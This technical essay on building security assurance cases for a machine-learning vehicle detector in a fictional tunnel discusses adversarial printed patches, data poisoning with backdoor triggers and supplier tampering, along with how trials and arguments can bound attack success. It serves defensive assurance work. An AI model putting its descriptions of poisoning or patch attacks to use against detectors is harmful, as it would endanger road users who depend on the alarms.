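The trials must be independent, so 600 images of one parked van count as one trial. If the developer prints 20 patterns and makes 30 stops with each, it has made 600 stops but sampled only 20 patterns. Even if none of the 20 works, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of such patterns that work is about 14 per cent, far above 0.5 per cent. To support the threshold, the developer needs a new pattern for each trial and varied vehicles, positions and lighting.

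Even testing 598 different patterns supports the claim only for attackers who pick a pattern of the same kind at random. If 3 in 1,000 such patterns work, the detector meets the threshold, but an attacker who owns the same camera unit can try 1,000 at home, expect to find about three that work, and bring one to the tunnel. The developer can partly allow for this by having the testers do the same search and counting only their best patterns as trials.

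The conclusion no longer holds once attackers have a new method. Suppose the detector passes all 598 trials in March, and in June somebody publishes a method whose patterns hide the vehicle in 40 of 100 stops. If both attempts each year use it, the operator should expect 80 successes per century instead of one. The March calculation is still correct for the March patterns, and 10,000 more trials with those patterns would not reveal the problem. The 95 per cent confidence accounts for bad luck in the sampling, but not for the chance that attackers will use something the testers never tried.

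The claim in the assurance case should therefore read: "With 95 per cent confidence, a patch produced by the methods in the March test protocol succeeds in at most 0.5 per cent of attempts." The developer can't support a similar claim about the contaminated images in this way, because it can't sample triggers it doesn't know.

The new attack doesn't change the threshold of 0.005, which comes from the tolerated harm and the number of attempts, but the earlier evidence no longer shows that the system meets it. The developer can retrain the network and repeat the trials with the new method, or it can rely more on the radar. If the cameras miss 40 per cent of the patched vehicles, the radar may miss at most 1 in 80 of those (0.4 × 0.0125 = 0.005). Supporting that figure at 95 per cent confidence would take 239 independent trials in which the cameras miss the vehicle and the radar detects it.

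## Building a structured argument from the documents

The tunnel's developer now has a threshold, a plan for patch trials and a figure for the radar, and still has to connect them in one argument. Argument patterns offer a starting point. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected 92 studies on such patterns from two decades. But publication is weak evidence that a pattern works. The paper cites a survey of twenty studies on formal assurance arguments, many of which speculated about the benefits without concrete proof.

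### A safety pattern for learned components

The University of York developed AMLAS, a process and a set of GSN patterns for arguing that a learned component is safe. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and fills in one pattern. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system, puts the total at 34 items of evidence. AMLAS covers only the learned component, and engineers must get the tolerated risk from regulation or domain experts.

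*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the AMLAS argument patterns with a road-sign detector. The detector must score at least 0.90 for finding and locating stop signs, even as six conditions vary, including rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. Each condition has three or four settings, which gives 1,728 combinations that testers can sample sensibly. An attacker's printed patch of 100 by 100 pixels, even in black and white, has 2^10,000 possible patterns, and the attacker looks for the worst one. Adding "printed pattern" as a seventh condition would therefore not turn AMLAS into a security pattern.

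The data stage has a similar gap. AMLAS assesses whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, but a contaminated set of images can meet all four criteria. In the road-sign example, staff check a random sample of the labels. If a supplier had mislabelled 100 of 100,000 images, a check of 1,000 would have about a 37 per cent chance of missing them all. Checking labels would not reveal clean-label poisoning, because the labels are correct. The example's developer also considers starting from a network trained for an autonomous truck, because the driving scenes are similar. That is a reasonable safety justification, but a security argument would also have to address who could have tampered with the truck's network.

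The road-sign case is an illustration, but Paterson and colleagues also report real applications to a system that recommends drug doses for sepsis, to the pedestrian brake and to a wildfire alert, for which the team published a complete argument. Clinical use of a prostate cancer tool revealed hazards that the original analysis had missed, and the team revised the analysis. These projects are good evidence that people can apply AMLAS from start to finish, but they don't establish whether the resulting systems fail less often.

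### Patterns that start from attackers or from the law

Mohamad and colleagues developed CASCADE as a security pattern for carmakers. The person writing the case lists the assets worth protecting, states a security goal for each, and works out how an attacker could defeat each goal. For every attack path, the writer claims that the company has accepted, reduced or transferred the risk, and attaches evidence.

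CASCADE is useful for the tunnel because it adds two kinds of claim, each needing its own support: that the sub-claims at one level cover everything relevant (completeness), and that the evidence for a claim is good enough (confidence). The tunnel's diagram would therefore include the claim that printed patches and contaminated images are the only attacks that matter, and an assessor could challenge it.

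Mohamad tried CASCADE on a headlamp example with a cybersecurity expert from Volvo Trucks, and then in a case study at a large medical device manufacturer. The expert found that the method fitted the company's way of working, and the medical study identified 17 uses for security cases. These trials evaluated whether companies could use the method. They did not test whether a finished case exposes weaknesses that engineers would otherwise miss, and neither involved attacks on a neural network.

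Researchers at IBM and fortiss, an institute in Munich, have built arguments around the AI Act, mostly for large language models (LLMs). *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) lists 23 duties in the Act that concern safety, security or robustness, 15 of which apply to providers of high-risk systems. Many of the duties contain words like "appropriate" or "suitable". Until standards define these words, a provider has to choose a strategy and justify it, and an assurance argument is well suited to this. The paper's GSN fragment justifies a strategy for Article 15(5) whose defences include an input filter against suspicious characters. For the tunnel, the corresponding claim would be that "0.5 per cent is an appropriate limit", supported by a decision of the road authority.

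The same group sketched two fuller cases in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024), one for LLMs that translate computer code and one for LLMs that handle ordinary language. The diagrams include counterclaims, such as that complex edge cases may get past the defences. The group expects some attacks to succeed and judges the strength of a case by how well the system deals with them. The tunnel's developer should adopt that attitude but not the group's definition of an attack, which includes harmless inputs that cause trouble by accident. The tunnel's tolerated rate counts deliberate attempts, and counting muddy lorries as well would make it meaningless.

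So far these cases are illustrations. *Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning for EUAIA Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) describes an early prototype that uses GPT-2, an old and small language model, and leaves its evaluation to future work. A companion paper, *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation* (2024), proposes to formalise and reassess LLM security continuously.

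### Arguments that software can query or calculate

That proposal led to *OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025), a tool for maintaining arguments that translates the GSN standard into a database with logical rules. If the developer marks an assumption as invalid, the software marks every claim that depends on it as invalid too, but it correctly does not treat a claim as valid just because an assumption behind it is valid. The developer can also attach a defeater to a claim, find claims that lack evidence, or list all evidence more than 180 days old.

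The team tested OntoGSN as a database. They wrote queries for 15 questions that engineers and auditors might ask, ran an automatic scan for design errors, fixed most of the errors it found, and checked the rules for contradictions. OntoGSN does not check whether the statements in an argument are valid, so a box reading "no patch can ever fool this network" would pass as long as it was properly connected.

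A group at the University of Southampton went further and calculated results from the evidence. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, turn the techniques in MITRE ATLAS into executable rules. An assessor inspects a project's files and scores each security control from 0 to 3. The strength of a countermeasure is then

*μ* = min(weakest mandatory control, strongest alternative control)

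Suppose that a countermeasure against poisoned data has two mandatory controls, dated image records (scored 3) and restricted access (scored 1), and one alternative control (scored 2). Its strength is the lower of the scores for the weakest mandatory control and the alternative control, min(1, 2) = 1, so excellent records don't compensate for poorly restricted access. If any countermeasure that the rules treat as essential scores 0, the attack gets the highest feasibility score, 3.

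Huang and colleagues used a solver to prove 302 properties of the rules, including that strengthening a control never makes an attack more feasible. They then assessed five open-source projects against 54 techniques. For one of these, Ultralytics, which maintains a version of the YOLO object detector, they raised a set of controls to the top score on paper, and the number of techniques at the highest feasibility fell from 42 to 38. In every project, at least one technique stayed at the highest level. They also added two real controls to copies of two projects, and in each copy the feasibility of one technique dropped by one level.

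This is the most thorough evaluation in the group, but it included no attacks. The proofs establish that the calculation is consistent, not that a low score stops an attacker. The trial used the 15 of 62 controls that are visible in public files, and none of the 15 measures whether a crafted image fools the model. For the tunnel, the method suits the supplier and software controls much better than it suits the printed patch.

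### An argument for the tunnel

The argument below is an original one for the fictional tunnel, and no standards body or research group has reviewed it. Its figures are invented. Each of the lowest claims is followed by the document that supplies wording, a checklist or a test method. In GSN, a hollow diamond marks a claim that still lacks support. Here, a diamond (◇) means that none of the documents supplies anything usable, so the developer has to work out how to support the claim.

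- C0. Of all attempts to hide a stopped vehicle so that another driver hits it, at most 0.5 per cent succeed, meaning that the system raises no alarm within 60 seconds.
  - Attacker: has up to Moderate attack potential and knows the network and its defences. Can attach a printed pattern of up to one square metre, or can alter up to 1 per cent of the supplier's images and later attach a trigger to a vehicle. (NIST taxonomy for the vocabulary, Common Criteria for the effort scale.)
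  - Tolerated rate: one success per century at two attempts a year. ◇
  - Assumption: outsiders cannot reach the computers that run the network. A conventional security case has to support this.
  - C1. The threat analysis has identified the attacks that matter.
    - C1.1. It covers every class for predictive AI in the NIST taxonomy and every applicable technique in a dated version of ATLAS. (Both documents.)
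    - C1.2. It follows each attack through to the barriers. (CASCADE's attack paths.)
    - C1.3. Attacks outside both lists do not push the success rate above 0.5 per cent. ◇
    - Defeater: the lists omit an attack that works. Answer: an independent team, free to ignore the lists, attacks the whole tunnel and finds no route past C4.
  - C2. A printed pattern rarely hides a vehicle from the cameras.
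    - C2.1. The testers knew the network and its patch filter and used the strongest published methods. (NIST's advice on testing defences; EN 304 223 on independent testers.)
    - C2.2. In road trials, the cameras missed at most 5 per cent of vehicles with a pattern. (ISO/IEC 24029-1 for the test plan.)
    - C2.3. Making a better pattern takes more than Moderate attack potential. (Common Criteria, although its method for neural networks is still in preparation.)
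    - Defeater: somebody publishes a stronger method. Answer: new trials with that method, or proof that C4 holds even when the cameras miss far more.
  - C3. Contaminated data have not given the network hidden behaviour.
    - C3.1. The developer can trace every image to a camera, a date and the person who labelled it. (EN 304 223, but only for public data; the contract has to cover the rest.)
    - C3.2. No single person at the supplier or the developer can alter images or labels unnoticed. (AIC4 for the developer's side.)
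    - C3.3. Any pre-trained network came from a source under the same controls. (EN 304 223 on external providers.)
    - C3.4. The developer's checks find at least 95 per cent of contaminations that testers plant. (Possibly prEN 18282, which has a heading for such tests; the 95 per cent is the developer's own.)
    - Defeater: the network has a backdoor whose trigger nobody has tried. Answer: a second detector that learned from other data, or trials of C4 with the cameras switched off.
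  - C4. When the cameras miss a vehicle, the radar and the operator together fail to raise the alarm in at most 0.5 per cent of cases.
    - C4.1. The radar detects the kinds of vehicle that an attacker would choose. ◇
    - C4.2. The operator notices a warning and closes the tunnel in time. (EN 304 223 on human oversight; the timing comes from drills.)
    - C4.3. Nothing in the attack disables the cameras and the back-ups together. ◇
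    - Defeater: the attacker picks a vehicle that both sensors find difficult. Answer: joint trials with the most difficult vehicles that testers can find.
  - C5. The evidence still fits the system in the tunnel and the attacks in use.
    - C5.1. A change to the network, the cameras or the radar triggers new tests. (EN 304 223 on updates; AMLAS on deployment.)
    - C5.2. A named person reviews new attacks every month. (ATLAS releases and NIST editions.)
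    - C5.3. The developer completes new tests before attackers use a new method. ◇
    - Defeater: the attackers are faster. Answer: drill records showing that the operator can switch to closer supervision within hours of a warning.

The four lowest claims marked with a diamond all concern what would happen in the tunnel, while most of the others concern what the developer has done. ISO/IEC 24029-2 is absent because a proof about faint changes to an image does not support any of these claims. A developer who already has such proofs will be tempted to attach them to C2, and an assessor should ask what the proofs add to that claim.

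### How the cameras and the back-ups combine

An attack succeeds if the cameras miss the vehicle and the back-ups then fail as well. If *c* is the probability of a camera miss and *b* the probability that the radar and the operator also fail in those cases, the success rate is *c* × *b*. It would be natural to think that a back-up with *b* = 10 per cent is enough, because the patch trials put *c* at 5 per cent:

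| Attack | Cameras miss (*c*) | Back-ups also fail (*b*) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern made with known methods | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Pattern made with a new, better method | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Trigger for a working backdoor | 100% | 10% | 10% |

The value in the last row is twenty times the tolerated rate, so the 0.5 per cent figure in C4 comes from the poisoning attack, although the patch is the more obvious threat. The developer can test this figure without knowing any trigger, by switching off the cameras and stopping vehicles in front of the radar. As with the patch threshold, 598 independent stops without a failure would support the figure with 95 per cent confidence.

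An assessor may ask why the developer needs C2 and C3 if C4 can reach the target alone. One reason is that relying on C4 alone would leave no margin when the radar is out of service. Another is that the trials cover only the vehicles the testers used, and a competent attacker will look for a vehicle that radar detects badly, such as a low trailer with little metal.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes the same difficulty for safety. A hard case is likely to defeat both channels of a redundant system, so engineers can't multiply two separately measured failure rates. The paper calls dividing a reliability target between dependent channels an open challenge. For the tunnel, *b* has to come from trials with the vehicles and patterns that the cameras miss, or at least with vehicles chosen to be equally difficult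 for the radar.

The operator needs the same caution. Hawkins and colleagues allow a human fallback to reduce the burden on the learned component, but warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An operator who has seen the system work correctly for three years may dismiss a radar warning because the camera network reports an empty road. Drills should therefore include unannounced cases in which the radar correctly detects something the cameras miss.

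If the back-ups miss as many as 2 per cent of attempts, the developer should say so and split C0. The developer could keep the patch claim, because 5 per cent of 2 per cent is 0.1 per cent. For the trigger, the developer could claim only that at most 2 per cent of attempts succeed, unless C3 gives a reason to believe that no backdoor exists.

### Provenance, suppliers and tests against poisoning

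Clean test accuracy is the evidence that developers are most likely to offer for C3, and a little algebra shows why it does not settle the matter. Let *m* be the network's miss rate for ordinary vehicles, *t* its miss rate for vehicles with the trigger, and *s* the share of test vehicles that carry the trigger. The test measures

(1 − *s*)*m* + *st*

If no test vehicle carries the trigger, *s* is 0 and the result is *m*, whatever the value of *t*. So a network that misses every triggered vehicle gets the same score as a clean one. Even if one vehicle in 10,000 carried the trigger, the test would record one extra miss, which nobody would notice among about 100 ordinary ones.

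If the same supplier delivers both the training and the test images, it can label triggered vehicles as empty road in both sets, and the test will then count the backdoor's output as correct. AMLAS requires verification data to be collected and managed independently of the model's development, which is a good rule against careless overlap. For security, the test images should also come from a different supplier or from the developer's own cameras.

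Provenance records show only where an image came from and who has handled it. Their value depends on how early they begin. If the camera computes a hash when it takes the picture, a dishonest employee can't alter the image later without leaving a mismatch. But the same employee could put stickers on real vehicles before they are photographed, and the records for every contaminated image would be accurate. Labels need their own log because a hash of the image won't reveal a changed label.

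Supplier controls target the person. The developer could require two people to approve each batch of labels, keep a log of every change, and inspect the supplier's premises without notice. Mohamad found that purchasing staff at a carmaker wanted to include security cases in supplier contracts, both as evidence at delivery and to track progress before then. The image supplier could likewise deliver its own small assurance case, which the developer would attach under C3.2. Suppliers may want to keep parts of their cases confidential, and Mohamad suggests treating those parts as a black box with a description attached. The tunnel's case would then have to record that nobody at the developer has seen those parts.

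The controls that Huang and colleagues score include fixed software versions, published hashes for released models, and inventories of software components. These matter for C3.3 because they make it harder to swap a pre-trained network unnoticed. They offer no protection if the network's original author planted a backdoor.

Testers can check the controls by rehearsing with deliberately contaminated copies of the image set, provided that the developer's staff don't know which copies are affected. If the staff catch 59 out of 59 independent contaminations, the developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the checks miss at most 5 per cent of contaminations of this kind. As with the patch trials, the claim doesn't cover methods the testers never tried. Some of the copies should be clean, because otherwise staff who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

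A second network can help when all these checks fail. If the developer trains one network on images from supplier A and another on images from supplier B, B's network will not have learned to respond to a trigger that A planted. A disagreement between the networks would raise a warning. This works better against backdoors than against printed patches, which often fool both networks. It also requires the suppliers to be independent, which they are not if they buy images from the same photographer.

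Each piece of evidence has a different blind spot, so it makes sense to combine them, but the combination still does not yield a probability that the network is clean. C3 is therefore the branch with the most activity behind it and the weakest quantitative support, and C0 depends on C4 to compensate.

### Keeping the claims valid

The cameras' own output doesn't reveal a successful attack, because the network reports an empty road. This limits what the deployment stage of AMLAS can do for C5. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which compares the component's performance with its requirements during use, from offline monitoring, which looks for wider changes that could make the requirements unsuitable. In the tunnel, online monitoring needs an outside reference, and the simplest option is to log every time the radar reports a vehicle and the cameras don't. Most entries will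 be ordinary errors, but a cluster involving similar stickers would deserve investigation.

Offline monitoring should check the assumption of two attempts a year. If the police find patches on four vehicles in six months, the tolerated success rate per attempt falls to a quarter of its former value, and the existing trials no longer support C0 even though the system has not changed. A tool like OntoGSN can show which claims depend on that assumption if somebody marks it as invalid.

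The last condition may be the hardest to meet. Mohamad found that companies mostly handle security evidence team by team, without an organisation-wide framework, and that their difficulties are more organisational than technical. In the tunnel example, the developer holds the patch trials, the supplier holds the image records and the road operator holds the radar log. The contract should name one person who can withdraw a claim when any of this evidence changes.

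### Conformity arguments and their missing step

A developer could avoid most of this work with a much shorter argument:

- Claim: the tunnel system is secure.
  - Sub-claim: the system and the organisations behind it meet every provision of EN 304 223.
    - Evidence: a table with 72 rows, one for each provision.

This is a conformity argument, whereas C0 concerns what happens when somebody attacks, so it needs a property argument. Getting from the sub-claim to the claim requires a premise that the short argument leaves out: "Any system that meets every provision keeps this attacker's success rate at or below 0.5 per cent." That premise is plainly doubtful, because most of the provisions concern processes, and two developers can follow the same processes and end up with very different networks.

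Researchers could in principle test the premise by using the same methods to attack detectors from companies that meet the standard and from companies that don't, then comparing the miss rates. If the detectors from conforming companies had much lower miss rates, a table of provisions would be evidence about patches. None of the documents contains such a comparison.

One advantage of conformity arguments that critics tend to underrate is consistency. Two assessors are more likely to agree on whether a dated threat model exists than on whether a team of testers tried hard enough. But when two assessors scored the same 30 controls for Huang and colleagues, they gave identical scores in only 60 per cent of cases and came within one level in 97 per cent. They disagreed mostly where a document described a practice but no file proved that anyone followed it. A provision that requires a specific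 record should therefore produce more consistent verdicts than one that requires good practice.

Checking records also costs less, since nobody has to close the tunnel to do it. CASCADE has a block for claims that apply to all of a company's products, such as a security policy, so the developer would pay for the evidence in that block once and reuse it for every tunnel.

Process evidence can also reduce the amount of testing, at least in theory. Zhao and colleagues propose to start from a partial belief about a system's failure rate, drawn from how its makers developed it, and to assume the worst that is compatible with that belief. Trials then raise or lower the confidence. They illustrate the method with numerical examples, and it is easy to adapt one to the tunnel. Suppose that good processes make the developer confident to a degree *q* that at most 0.1 per cent of attempts succeed. In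 the worst case, the remaining belief sits just above the limit of 0.5 per cent. After *n* trials without a success for the attacker, the confidence that the system meets the limit is

*q* × 0.999^*n* / (*q* × 0.999^*n* + (1 − *q*) × 0.995^*n*)

The developer needs 734 clean trials to reach 95 per cent confidence with *q* at 50 per cent, but only 187 with *q* at 90 per cent. (The earlier figure of 598 comes from a method that uses no prior belief.) Process evidence would thus save nearly three-quarters of the trials if it justified raising *q* from 50 to 90 per cent. The claim that it does is the missing premise identified earlier, and without data on conforming systems, the 90 per cent is a guess. The method also assumes independent trials and a stable mix of inputs, and an attacker with a new technique changes that mix.

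Conformity arguments are most justified where nobody can obtain evidence of effect. For example, a developer can't sample unknown triggers, so no number of tests on the finished network will show that it has no backdoor. Restricted access, supplier inspections and records of origin are then the best evidence available, and it would be a mistake to reject them for being indirect. A developer asked for a measured rate instead would have nothing to offer.

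People also sometimes want to know about conformity itself. When Mohamad and colleagues ranked the uses of security cases at a carmaker, the top five included proving compliance to authorities and showing in court that the company had taken sufficient preventive action. A judge who asks whether the tunnel's developer was careless needs to see what the developer did before the collision, and a table of provisions with dated records shows this better than a miss rate does.

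Whether evidence is adequate depends on how the claim is worded. In the tunnel's argument, claims C3.1 and C3.2 are only that the images are traceable and that no one person could alter them alone. Both rest largely on conformity evidence, which can support claims this limited. If the developer reworded them as "the supplier's images are clean", the same records would not be enough.
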